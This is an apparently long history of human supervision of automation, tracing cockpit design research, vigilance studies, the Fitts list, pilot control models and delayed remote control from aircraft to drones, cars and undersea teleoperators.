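# Human supervision of automation: from airline cockpits to drones and driverless cars

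## Supervising an automated vehicle: the basic ideas

Human supervision of automation is the work left to a person once a machine has taken over all or part of a task that people used to do. Airline pilots do this work for most of a flight, drone operators do it from a desk, and drivers do it when their car steers itself down a motorway. In each case the supervisor has to set a goal for the machine, watch it, notice when something goes wrong, work out the fault, and take over.

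Researchers have divided the job in slightly different ways. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describes a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made diagnosis a separate step in a short essay, *Automation*. The five steps above combine planning and instructing, separate noticing from watching, and leave out learning, which mostly happens between trips.

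### The equipment, and the field that studies it

An autopilot keeps an aircraft on a chosen path without a pilot's hands on the controls. A computer works out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and electric motors called servos move them. In many aircraft, a flight director does the more complex calculations, such as how to join a course in a crosswind, and shows the result as bars on the pilot's display. A flight management computer stores the route as a list of waypoints (positions on the map) and switches to the next waypoint each time the aircraft reaches one. A glass cockpit is a flight deck that has a flight management computer, and computer screens in place of most dials.

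A drone, or remotely piloted aircraft, has no pilot on board. Someone flies or supervises it from a ground control station, a set of consoles that usually shows a moving map, the aircraft's instrument readings and video from its cameras. The station sends commands to the aircraft over a radio or satellite link.

Human factors research studies how well people and equipment fit together. Sheridan and Hennessy divided its history since the Second World War into three waves. Researchers first worked on displays and controls, then on the person and machine as one coupled system, and then on people who direct a computer that does the controlling. Sheridan and Hennessy admitted to being "neophytes" at designing for the third wave. They also described a persistent problem of method. Researchers can observe real operations, where they control very little; they can build costly simulators; or they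 can run small laboratory tasks, which may leave out whatever matters most.

### Five steps in three vehicles

Suppose an air traffic controller tells an airline crew to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, due west. The pilot dials in 270 and engages the autopilot's heading function. This sets the goal, and the pilot immediately starts monitoring. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for private pilots, says to check on the display that the chosen function has engaged, then check that the aircraft follows the intended track. The FAA asks more of airline crews. Under its *Flightpath Management* (2022), every pilot on the flight deck should know the current and desired flightpaths and be able to fly the aircraft to the desired one by hand.

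Now the controller clears the crew back to their stored route, and the pilot forgets to change the setting. An autopilot flying a heading ignores the route in the flight management computer, so the aircraft stays on that heading. Nothing has broken, so there may be no alarm. The pilot has to notice on the map that the aircraft is moving away from the planned route, and can then find the cause by reading the setting on the display. Taking over might mean pressing one button, or disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand. The FAA warns strongly against pushing on the controls while the autopilot is engaged. Some pilots have done this to help the autopilot, which responded by running the trim (the adjustment that balances the aircraft in pitch) to its limit. In more than a few of these cases the pilot lost control and the aircraft crashed.

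A drone operator typically sets the goal by entering waypoints and altitudes, and many drones can't be flown with a stick. The operator watches a screen and can't feel a lurch or hear the engine change, so they can notice a problem only if the sensors pick it up and the link transmits it. Diagnosis is also harder, because a frozen picture could come from a fault in the camera, the link or the aircraft. To take over, the operator sends new commands, which can arrive late over a satellite link. If the link fails, the operator can't take over, and the drone follows a lost-link plan that somebody loaded beforehand, so part of the fifth step has to happen before takeoff.

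In cars, drivers commonly supervise adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows for traffic ahead, and lane-keeping, which steers between the lines. The driver sets a speed and a following gap, then has to watch both the road and the car. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* describes a typical fault in which adaptive cruise control, on a curve, can start tracking a car in another lane instead of the one directly ahead. The driver feels the car speed up or slow down for no visible reason and has to brake or steer. Researchers call this return of control from automation to a person a takeover.

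Drivers get far less time for all this. Don Norman, in *Essays & Articles*, estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand an anomaly, in which time a car at 60 miles per hour covers about 900 feet. He points out that airline pilots can take minutes because at cruising altitude they have five or six miles of air below them. Pilots close to the runway don't have minutes either. But a driver can brake before understanding a fault. The FAA similarly advises pilots in doubt to keep the aircraft on its cleared track and altitude, use as little automation as possible, and sort out the problem from there. So the fifth step can come before the fourth, and in a car it often must.

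### Control loops, and being in or out of them

A control loop is a cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target, acting on the difference and measuring again. The turn to 270 degrees is one example. A simple autopilot could set the bank angle equal to k × (target heading − current heading), with a cap of 30 degrees, which is about the most that autopilots normally use. With k = 1, an aircraft heading 250 degrees would bank 20 degrees to the right. At 260 degrees the bank would be 10 degrees, and at 270 the wings would be level. Real systems use more terms, including airspeed, but they follow the same cycle, as does a pilot turning by hand, using eyes and arms.

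A person can control a machine by hand or supervise a computer that controls it, setting the computer's goals, watching it, and stepping in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition of supervisory control requires the computer to close the control loop itself, through its own sensors and actuators. Their looser definition also includes cases where the computer only condenses data for a display, or turns a command into detailed actions without checking the result. Supervisors may be unable to tell these cases apart, because everything reaches them through the computer. Their simplest example of a supervisor is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing.

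*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as a set of nested loops. The inner loop of steering and pedal movements lasts from milliseconds to seconds, the middle loop of manoeuvres such as lane changes takes seconds to minutes, and the outer loop of navigation takes minutes to hours. Lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control take over most of the inner loop and leave the others to the driver. In manual driving, however, the loops depend on one another. Steering requires regular looks at the road, which are also how a driver spots hazards, so a driver who no longer steers has lost one strong reason to look.

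The phrase "out of the loop" goes back at least to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control, in which a computer could direct planes and leave the controller out. In its aviation sense it describes an operator who no longer controls a system and so is slower to notice and correct its failure. Merat and colleagues cite experiments by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, published from 1979, in which pilots without manual control were slower to detect changes in how the system responded, and recovered less well. For cars, Merat and colleagues wanted a finer division:

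- In the loop: the driver physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation.
- On the loop: the car does the controlling, and the driver monitors.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor, whether or not the driver's hands are on the wheel.

By this definition, a person who steers by hand while reading a text message is out of the loop, and a pilot who watches an autopilot closely is on the loop. Merat and colleagues treat these as points along a continuum. They acknowledged in 2018 that people had often suggested automation weakens drivers' ability to step in "but currently without concrete evidence". The FAA says the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane", whether the autopilot is on or off. The FAA is assigning responsibility, while Merat and colleagues are describing what a person's hands and eyes are doing, so a driver can be fully responsible for a car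 while completely out of the loop.

### What supervisors get wrong, and why

People find it hard to stay attentive while monitoring a system. They detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth measured in the 1940s. Complacency means checking an automatic system too rarely because it has been reliable, as when a pilot stops scanning the instruments after a hundred uneventful flights. Automation bias means following an automatic aid, or waiting for it, instead of checking other evidence, as when a pilot follows the flight director into a turn despite a conflicting compass reading. Trust affects both. Sheridan and Hennessy argued that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of its actual record. An operator with too little trust wastes effort on checking and may end up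 doing the task by hand.

Good watching produces situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. According to EBSCO's *Situational awareness*, pilots used the idea as early as the Second World War, and the psychologist Mica Endsley defined it by these three levels in 1988. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control perceives brake lights several cars ahead, understands that traffic is stopping, and foresees that the car may not slow until the vehicle directly in front does. A driver who only perceives the lights will be surprised if the car does not slow when traffic ahead does.

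Diagnosis often depends on knowing the system's mode, the setting that determines what it is trying to do and how it responds to the same input. *History and future of human-automation interaction*, by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, gives an example from driving. Adaptive cruise control slows for a slower vehicle, but ordinary cruise control in the same car does not. A driver who believes adaptive cruise control is on when the car is in ordinary cruise control will wait for the car to brake, but it won't. Believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another is called mode confusion. The pilot who flew on past the stored route made the same mistake.

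Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines, and designers make it long before anyone drives the car or flies the plane. In a car with lane-keeping, for example, the machine steers and the driver looks out for pedestrians. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) observed that designers had traditionally assigned each task entirely to either a person or a machine, and explored levels in between as a way to keep the operator involved. Janssen and colleagues point out that automating a task changes what people do with the rest of their attention. A driver whom the designer freed to watch traffic may pick up a phone instead.

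Several of the arrangements in use have names of their own:

- Partial driving automation, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering society SAE International, means that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road.
- A safety driver is a person in a test vehicle whose paid job is to supervise its automated driving.
- In remote assistance, staff elsewhere advise a driverless car, which still does its own driving.
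- In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car over a data link.
- Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise. Sheridan and Hennessy had already described one supervisor and computer serving many lower-level controllers.

### Three vehicles in order

| Year | Vehicle | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Aircraft | Lawrence Sperry demonstrates a gyroscopic autopilot in Paris, his hands visibly off the controls |
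| 1935 | Drone | Britain flies the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled target aircraft |
| 1947 | Aircraft | A US Air Force transport crosses the Atlantic on autopilot, takeoff and landing included |
| 1958 | Car | Chrysler offers cruise control |
| 1982 | Aircraft | The Boeing 767 enters airline service with a glass cockpit |
| 1994 | Drone | The Predator, a long-endurance military drone, makes its first flight |
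| Late 1990s | Car | Carmakers begin to sell adaptive cruise control |
| 2015 | Car | Tesla releases Autopilot, which combines steering and speed control under the driver's supervision |
| 2020 | Car | Waymo opens a ride service in the Phoenix area to the public, with nobody in the driver's seat |

Aviation researchers had decades of results by the time partly automated cars went on sale. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, found that researchers studying drivers in these cars were seeing many of the same problems that pilots had shown, and complained that the car industry had paid little attention to what aviation researchers had learned. Aviation's earlier experience doesn't make it the source of everything that followed, because engineers can run into the same problem independently, and two operators can make similar mistakes for different reasons.

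There are also good reasons to doubt that lessons from the cockpit fully apply to drones and cars. Hart points out in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* that airlines automated in a much simpler and more structured setting than public roads, and still have not removed the pilot. Janssen and colleagues stress that the new users of automation are often amateurs with no training in the system and little idea of its limits. Airline pilots train and work under rules that make monitoring part of the job, and they have a colleague in the next seat. Drone operators may have the training but lack the view from the cockpit, and most drivers have neither the training nor the colleague. This history therefore raises two questions: which ideas, methods and people drone and car designers actually took from aviation research, and which of its findings still held once the operator, the time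 available and the rules had changed.

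## From pilot error to the design of the cockpit, 1943 to 1951

Before the Second World War, engineers designed machines, and psychologists selected and trained the people who would use them. Fitts (1949) recalled in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* that psychologists had usually accepted whatever the engineers built and looked for ways to help people adapt to it. Engineers were responsible for accidents caused by broken parts, and the people who had chosen and trained the pilot were responsible for those caused by pilot error. Nobody had the job of asking whether the equipment had led the pilot to make a mistake.

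The research that changed this at first concerned pilots who moved levers by hand and read dials by eye, and had little to do with automation. Several of the same psychologists later asked which tasks designers should give to machines, and whether a person could supervise those machines.

### The wheel and the wedge

In 1943, some crews of the US Army Air Forces' B-17 and B-25 bombers and P-47 fighters were landing safely and then retracting the wheels on the runway. Alphonse Chapanis, a lieutenant and the only psychologist at Wright Field, the Ohio base that housed the Aero Medical Laboratory, was asked to explain why. Roscoe (1997) recounts the episode in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*. The crews had meant to retract the flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly enough to land. The flap and wheel controls sat side by side, and in most cases they were identical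 switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake.

The comparison with the C-47 was the main evidence that the controls were causing the error. If carelessness or poor training had been the cause, C-47 crews should have raised their wheels on the runway too. Chapanis had a small rubber-tyred wheel fixed to the end of the wheel control and a small wedge to the end of the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Psychologists call this shape coding, and it became standard worldwide after the war.

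Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake. Walsh (2022) writes in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* that the confusion virtually disappeared. Neither gives accident counts from before and after the change, and Roscoe was writing largely from memory half a century later. The evidence that the layout caused the error is therefore stronger than the evidence on how well the modification worked.

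### Tired pilots and a clock with no numbers

In Britain, Frederic Bartlett's group at Cambridge University had been working on equipment problems since 1939. One member, Kenneth Craik, built what became known as the Cambridge cockpit, a mock-up of a fighter cockpit whose instruments responded to the controls roughly as they would in flight. Pilots flew it on instruments for hours while the experimenters recorded their errors.

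Bartlett described the results in a lecture published in 1943. Tired pilots still made the correct movements, but at the wrong moment. They stopped reading the panel as one picture and dealt with each dial separately, and they forgot the dials at the edge, such as the fuel gauge. Many relaxed and made more errors once the end of the flight was in sight. The pilots also let the aircraft wander further off course before correcting it, while believing that they were flying as well as ever. Pilots who don't notice their standards slipping can't be relied on to report that they are too tired to continue.

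Norman Mackworth, another member of the group, studied how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could usefully keep watching a screen, which the Royal Air Force wanted to know. He sat people alone in front of a blank, unnumbered white clock face on which a black pointer jumped forward once a second. Twelve times in each half hour, or about once in 150 jumps, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. The watch lasted two hours without a break.

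The watchers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. Nearly all of the vigilance decrement therefore came within the first hour. Someone expecting a double jump could see it easily, so poor eyesight didn't cause the misses. Mackworth could prevent the decline by letting people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or by telling them after each signal whether they had caught it. Real supervisors rarely get such feedback, because when nothing goes wrong they don't find out how well they were watching.

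### Asking pilots about their mistakes

In the summer of 1945 Paul Fitts set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) collected its first year of research. The same year Fitts and Richard Jones, an Air Force captain, completed a study of 460 errors that pilots had made in operating controls, gathered from interviews and written accounts. According to Walsh, they started from the proposition that many accidents result directly from how designers shape equipment and where they place it in the cockpit.

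A newspaper story of the period, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, carried the shares from an Air Force study that is almost certainly this one:

- Half the errors consisted of operating the wrong control, such as lowering the flaps instead of the wheels.
- Nearly a fifth consisted of moving a control too far, not far enough or too slowly.
- Nearly a fifth consisted of forgetting to operate a control.
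- In the rest, pilots moved a control the wrong way, moved it by accident, or could not reach it.

One error in eight came from confusing the flap and wheel controls, years after Chapanis had worked out a remedy. The newspaper's expert, Robert Garrett of the Civil Aeronautics Board, said most aircraft still had the two controls in the same area, sometimes with the same shape. Garrett wanted standard cockpits but also more training, so pilots were still partly blamed.

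Fitts and Jones prepared a companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They asked pilots to describe anonymously and in detail an error they had made or had watched somebody else make, and accepted only first-hand accounts.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers, or a pointer and a turning dial | 18% | Reading the altimeter 1,000 feet wrong |
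| Reading an indication backwards | 17% | Taking a left bank for a right bank |
| Misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Taking an arm movement as an order to retract the wheels |
| Failing to see the markings clearly | 14% | Poor lighting, dirt or vibration |
| Confusing one instrument with another | 13% | Taking the manifold pressure gauge for the engine speed gauge |
| Believing an instrument that had failed | 9% | Following a dead flight indicator |
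| Misreading a scale | 6% | Taking an "8" on the compass for 8 degrees instead of 80 |
| Falling for an illusion | 5% | Feeling level while the instruments show a bank |
| Forgetting to check | 4% | Not looking at the fuel gauge before takeoff |

These shares are based on pilots' accounts. Fitts and Jones did not know how often pilots looked at each instrument, so one that pilots read constantly could collect more errors even if it were easy to read. Pilots who died from an error could not describe it, and the rest described what they remembered. Fitts accepted these limits and recommended such surveys for finding and defining problems that experimenters could then study. The lack of data on frequency also limits the conclusion that errors were not confined to pilots with a particular level of experience. Experience does not eliminate the errors, but experienced pilots may still make them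 less often.

The nine per cent who trusted a failed instrument most resemble the people who supervised automation in later decades. They could read the dial but had no sign that its reading was no longer valid.

*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) tested whether the categories fitted other machines by asking people adapted versions of the questions about aircraft, cars and computers. The categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors, and the control errors in cars and computers were very similar. This makes sense if grabbing the wrong lever is much the same mistake on any machine, while reading errors depend on the particular dial.

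### From a story to a new dial

The most common single error in the instrument study was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which occurred in 36 of the 270 accounts. The usual altimeter had three pointers on one dial, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. A pilot had to read all three and add them up, and could easily misread the thousands pointer when it was almost at the next number.

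Experimenters then changed the face of the instrument and compared the errors. Errors of 1,000 feet became less than a tenth as frequent, according to Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The researchers next wanted to know whether a single sensitive pointer combined with a counter, which shows the number in digits, would work for other long scales. Their method was to collect errors, find a common one, change the equipment and count again, which did not require better pilots.

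Not every finding led to a design change. The artificial horizon shows pilots whether the aircraft is level. Fitts and colleagues cited findings that novices read it faster and with fewer errors when its motion was reversed. That fits the 17 per cent of errors in which pilots read an instrument backwards. But novices had no habits to unlearn, and Western cockpits kept the moving horizon that working pilots already knew.

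Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, recalls that some people called this kind of work "knobs and dials engineering". He thinks makers of commercial aircraft were probably the first industry to take it seriously, and carmakers followed but often put styling and marketing first. Research on driving also influenced research on aircraft. Fitts drew on a 1939 study by Forbes and Holmes, who found that people could recognise roadside warning symbols at 800 feet or more when they had unlimited time. Drivers on an unfamiliar road, who had to call out each sign as soon as they noticed it, did so at 200 to 400 feet.

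### Which tasks should go to a machine?

Better dials did not settle how much of the work the person should do. Chapanis and others had worked out a way to compare the human and mechanical parts of a system, which Fitts explained with an example in which the machine contributes a typical error of 10 units and the person one of 50. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine as √(10² + 50²), or about 51. A perfect machine would reduce the total only to 50, or by about 2 per cent, so it is better to work on the larger error first.

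If the errors are related, as when a faulty gauge misleads the person reading it, the sum needs another term. With a correlation of 0.5, the total error is √(10² + 50² + 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 50), or about 56, and a perfect machine would reduce it by about 10 per cent. This still assumes that the person's error stays at 50 after the machine changes.

The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a new American system for guiding and separating aircraft, paid for a wider study in 1950. Ten psychologists, including Chapanis and Alexander Williams, a former naval aviator, wrote it, with Fitts as editor. They visited control centres, interviewed controllers and pilots, and revised their draft three times, first on the group's own recommendations and then in response to outside critics. Their main subject was air traffic control, but later designers applied their conclusions to many other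 kinds of machines.

Fitts and nine fellow psychologists described four possible systems. Machines could do everything, either alone or with people monitoring them. People could also perform certain critical functions while machines did the rest, or do most of the critical work with the help of better computers and displays. Sheridan and a colleague later extended this kind of scale to ten levels. To help planners choose among the four systems, the psychologists listed what people did better than the machines of 1951, and what the machines did better than people.

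| Better at it | Ability | Reason or example given in 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | The eye can catch a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night |
| People | Recognising patterns of light or sound | You know your own car from any angle, clean or dusty |
| People | Improvising and adapting procedures | A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for |
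| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the right part when needed | A controller remembers emergencies that he has seen or only heard about |
| People | Reasoning inductively, from many facts to a new principle | The original idea behind Einstein's theory |
| People | Exercising judgement | A controller can handle an emergency that matches no earlier one |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft on instruments |
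| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors and don't get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | People find it hard to clear their minds for the next task |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A computer can check every deduction from its rules, though people must supply the rules |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | A person can work effectively on only one hard problem at a time |

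Fitts and his colleagues admitted that some of this was little better than informed opinion, and that they couldn't foresee what machines people would build. The list compares people with the equipment of a particular year, so its entries were bound to become outdated.

### Who should monitor whom?

The ten psychologists were unusually firm in their view that people were, on the whole, poor monitors. They told engineers to be very cautious about assuming that a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it failed.

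They cited Mackworth for the claim that people become inattentive during long periods with little to do. They also argued that even if an alarm alerts a human monitor at the right moment, that person can't decide sensibly without knowing the traffic situation at that moment and shortly before it. This argument was complete in 1951, before researchers described the problem in terms of situation awareness and being out of the loop.

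They proposed reversing the roles, giving people active and interesting work and having machines check it and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways had long divided the work this way, with people keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Nearly half a century later, Roscoe called this once radical idea a cornerstone of modern system design.

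The evidence only weakly supported the advice. Mackworth's watchers sat alone in front of a meaningless pointer and could do nothing about what they saw, whereas pilots and controllers have other work, colleagues and some idea of when trouble is likely. The study acknowledged that people already monitored electrical substations, and that in special cases a person might be more dependable than a machine. It included the view that people monitor poorly among the hypotheses still to be tested, and suggested surveys of power plants and military lookout posts. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the study, wrote in the foreword that readers might dispute the claim that people are extremely poor monitors, but he thought research could settle the question. Experiments on pilots and other operators addressed it from the late 1970s.

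This warning also fits awkwardly with the list. According to the first entry, people are better than machines at detecting faint signals, yet after the first half hour Mackworth's watchers missed more than a quarter of signals that were not faint. Both can be true, because the list describes what people can do at their best, while a supervisor's job depends on how well they still perform in the second hour.

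### Interchangeable parts

Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked this approach in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* The first half of the title stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that designers who divide up tasks from such lists assume that people and machines have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so that a machine can take over one task and leave everything else as it was. In practice, giving a task to a machine changes the work that remains. The person now has to set up the machine, follow what it is doing and coordinate with it, which brings new strengths and weaknesses that the list could not have included. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can work together, instead of who should do what.

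This criticism seems essentially right to me about how people have used the list, but it is less fair to the psychologists who wrote it.

They had warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill at flying by hand. They had also found that a new type of flight progress board in control centres kept assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so they no longer learned the job by watching. In both cases new equipment changed people's abilities, which is the effect Dekker and Woods had in mind. One reviewer, Thomas Gordon, cautioned them in 1951 against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

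Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014, in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They judged it by criteria that philosophers use for scientific theories, including plausibility, simplicity and generality, and concluded that it does well. They called it an approximation that captures the main regularity in automation, that designers hand over a task when a machine does it better than a person. Critics had shown that the list leaves out a great deal, as any simple theory does.

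That is a good defence of the list as a description of how designers choose tasks to automate, but a weaker one of the list as a guide to what the person should do afterwards. A designer who applies the list to an airline flight will give the machine the routine work, the fast corrections and the calculations. The pilot keeps judgement and improvisation, which an uneventful flight seldom requires, and spends the remaining hours monitoring. The ten psychologists had warned engineers not to rely on people for monitoring.

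## Time delay and supervisory control, 1951 to 1978

While Fitts and his colleagues were listing what people and machines do well, control engineers wanted an equation for the pilot's behavior. They could use an autopilot's equations to predict whether its control loop would settle or oscillate, and they could do the same for a hand-flown aircraft if they knew how quickly and how strongly a pilot corrects an error.

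Many thought it impossible to describe a pilot's behavior mathematically. In 1930 two British researchers had argued that pilots would change the rule they followed, perhaps without noticing, when they switched aircraft. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, trace the first successful measurements to gunnery. During the Second World War the British electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how soldiers aimed a power-driven gun, hoping that their movements would follow roughly the same laws as an automatic aiming system. After the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar measurements of pilots.

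### A pilot who adapts to the aircraft

Duane McRuer headed an engineering company in California, and Ezra Krendel was a professor of operations research at the University of Pennsylvania. They illustrated the pilot's adaptability with recordings of a professional flying instructor who held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. An analogue computer simulated the aircraft. The target moved unpredictably, and a screen showed only the error, the gap between where the aircraft was and where it should have been.

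When the stick set the aircraft's rate of turn, the instructor moved it in proportion to the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the acceleration, as in a spacecraft with its dampers off, the instructor responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay was 0.43 seconds. With an unstable aircraft, whose error would keep growing without correction, the delay was 0.07 seconds. McRuer and Krendel estimated these delays by sliding one trace over another by eye, so they are approximate.

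The instructor's behaviour changed with the aircraft, but the instructor and aircraft together behaved in much the same way each time. Sheridan credits McRuer and his colleagues with the insight, in 1965, that engineers should therefore model the combination instead of the person alone. Their crossover model is

P × M = w × e^(−Ts) / s

P stands for the person's response and M for the machine's. The letter s comes from a notation that turns equations about change over time into algebra. Dividing by s means accumulating over time, and multiplying by e^(−Ts) means delaying by T seconds. Together, the person and machine correct an error at a speed of w times its size, after a total delay of T. If w is 3 radians per second and T is 0.3 seconds, an aircraft that is 1 degree off starts to return after 0.3 seconds, at 3 degrees per second, and slows as the error shrinks.

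The quantity w is the gain crossover frequency. At 3 radians per second, a full side-to-side swing takes about two seconds. The pilot can largely cancel much slower swings but has little effect on much faster ones.

### How much delay a pilot can stand

A pilot who corrects harder raises w and follows the target more closely, up to a point. Every correction lags behind the error that prompted it. Accumulating the correction over time puts it a quarter of a cycle behind, or 90 degrees. The delay adds another w × T radians, which is 57.3 × w × T degrees. If the lag reaches 180 degrees at the crossover frequency, each correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the aircraft further out, so the swings never die away. The stability margin is the distance from that limit:

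margin = 180 − 90 − 57.3 × w × T = 90 − 57.3 × w × T degrees

With T = 0.3 seconds and w = 3 radians per second, the margin is 90 − 51.6, or about 38 degrees. It would fall to zero if w rose to about 5.2 radians per second. Training can't remove the delay altogether. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical for a pilot and treat the delay as the ultimate limit on w.

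If the link to the aircraft adds 1.8 seconds, a delay of the kind that later troubled drone crews landing by satellite, T becomes 2.1 seconds. To keep the same margin, w × T must stay at 0.9, so w must fall to 0.9 / 2.1, or about 0.43 radians per second. The operator has to correct seven times more gently. An operator who kept correcting at 3 radians per second would lose control, because the limit is now about 0.75 radians per second.

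Gentler correction is less accurate. For disturbances that are slow compared with w, McRuer and Krendel estimate the typical error, as a share of the disturbance, by dividing the disturbance's highest frequency by w and then by √3. If that frequency is 0.2 radians per second, or about one cycle every half minute, the error is about 4 per cent of the disturbance without the link and 27 per cent with it.

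The crossover model applies only when a practised person gives full attention to one error on one display and the machine's behaviour stays constant. Even then, engineers have to treat part of the person's movement as random noise. The model has lasted well within those conditions. MathWorks' *Pilot Models* offers it as a ready-made block for simulations, and Roncolini and Quaranta (2023), in *Virtual pilot*, still described such models as fundamental to simulating a piloted vehicle. But the model assumes that the person corrects continuously, which people working through a long delay turned out not to do.

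### Move and wait

Interest in long delays came from spaceflight. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. With 0.3 seconds added for the operator, the margin disappears at about 0.54 radians per second, or five cycles a minute. In a NASA study, *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), people at Stanford University followed a moving target with a lag in the control loop. The fastest component of the target's motion reached up to 16 cycles a minute.

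At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sheridan and William Ferrell studied remote manipulators, mechanical arms that copy the movements of an operator's hand. The arms then in use were close to the operator, often joined by a direct linkage. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) timed a simple task with a delay between the movements of the hand and the arm. They found that in some circumstances they could predict how long the task would take from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

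Ferrell then tested both simple and complex tasks. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), he reported that most operators spontaneously gave up continuous control. They made a movement, stopped to wait for the result, and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy explains why the time was predictable. Operators waited once after each movement made without feedback, so the extra time was roughly the number of waits multiplied by the delay. For example, a 30-second job that needs eight waits would take about 54 seconds with a 3-second delay.

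In a later simulation of work in space, operators switched to move-and-wait once the delay reached a quarter of a second. The time they needed increased linearly with the delay, but they aligned the parts as accurately as before.

The strategy works only if the scene does not change while the operator waits. A block on a bench stays where the gripper left it, but an aircraft on final approach or a car in traffic keeps moving, so delay later became a more serious problem for drone pilots and remote drivers than it had been for Ferrell's operators.

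### Sending goals instead of movements

Operators can't shorten the delay, but they can wait less often if each command covers more of the job. The arm must then check its own progress, because operators on Earth would see a mistake too late. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed this approach in *IEEE Spectrum*, with a computer at the remote site making limited decisions while a person at home base supervised it.

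Ferrell and Sheridan also argued that, even without a delay, an arm may need to react faster than a distant operator can if it is about to hit something or drop an object. Two years later, they presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (1969) at an artificial intelligence conference.

Simon McCandlish, a student of Sheridan's, tested the idea in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967). His earlier experiments had suggested that operators managed about as well with intermittent pictures as with continuous ones, so several operators might share one video channel. In the new experiments, the operator called up a series of automatic programs at the remote site. This seemed to help when the task was hard for a person to do directly. This limited result came from a simulation and gave no reason to expect a benefit when the task was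 easy.

### Working on the seabed

In 1977 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research gave Sheridan's laboratory a contract to study the same problem under water. The result was *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a 188-page review by Sheridan and William Verplank. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. The undersea ones had to search for objects on the seabed, recover them and handle tools. The review covers the vehicles, their tasks, the control hardware, the programming languages for mechanical arms, and what researchers knew about the operators, and it ends with the research that was still needed.

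Sheridan's group saw a growing need for undersea teleoperators. Commercial divers were dying at an alarming rate in the North Sea, and crewed submersibles needed an expensive pressure hull and life support. Teleoperators avoided both problems, but their arms were clumsy and their cameras worked poorly in muddy water. Meanwhile, computers were becoming smaller and cheaper. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to add modest computer help while keeping a person in charge, because nobody yet had a fully independent robot or understood how to build one.

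An undersea vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which is far slower than radio. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, put the one-way delay at about 1 second for a depth of 5,000 feet. The channel was also narrow, so a coarse picture of 80,000 bits, sent at 10,000 bits a second, took 8 seconds to send. An operator's response to a picture therefore reached the vehicle at least 10 seconds after the camera took it.

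Verplank tried to keep the operator in manual control by adding a predictor, a symbol drawn on top of the old picture. The symbol responded at once to the joystick and showed the vehicle's position as predicted by a computer model. In a simulation, operators had to follow two ridges across rough ground. Without the predictor, they could follow a ridge only at very low speed and needed about five minutes and 40 pictures to complete one ridge, half the course. With it, they completed the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures.

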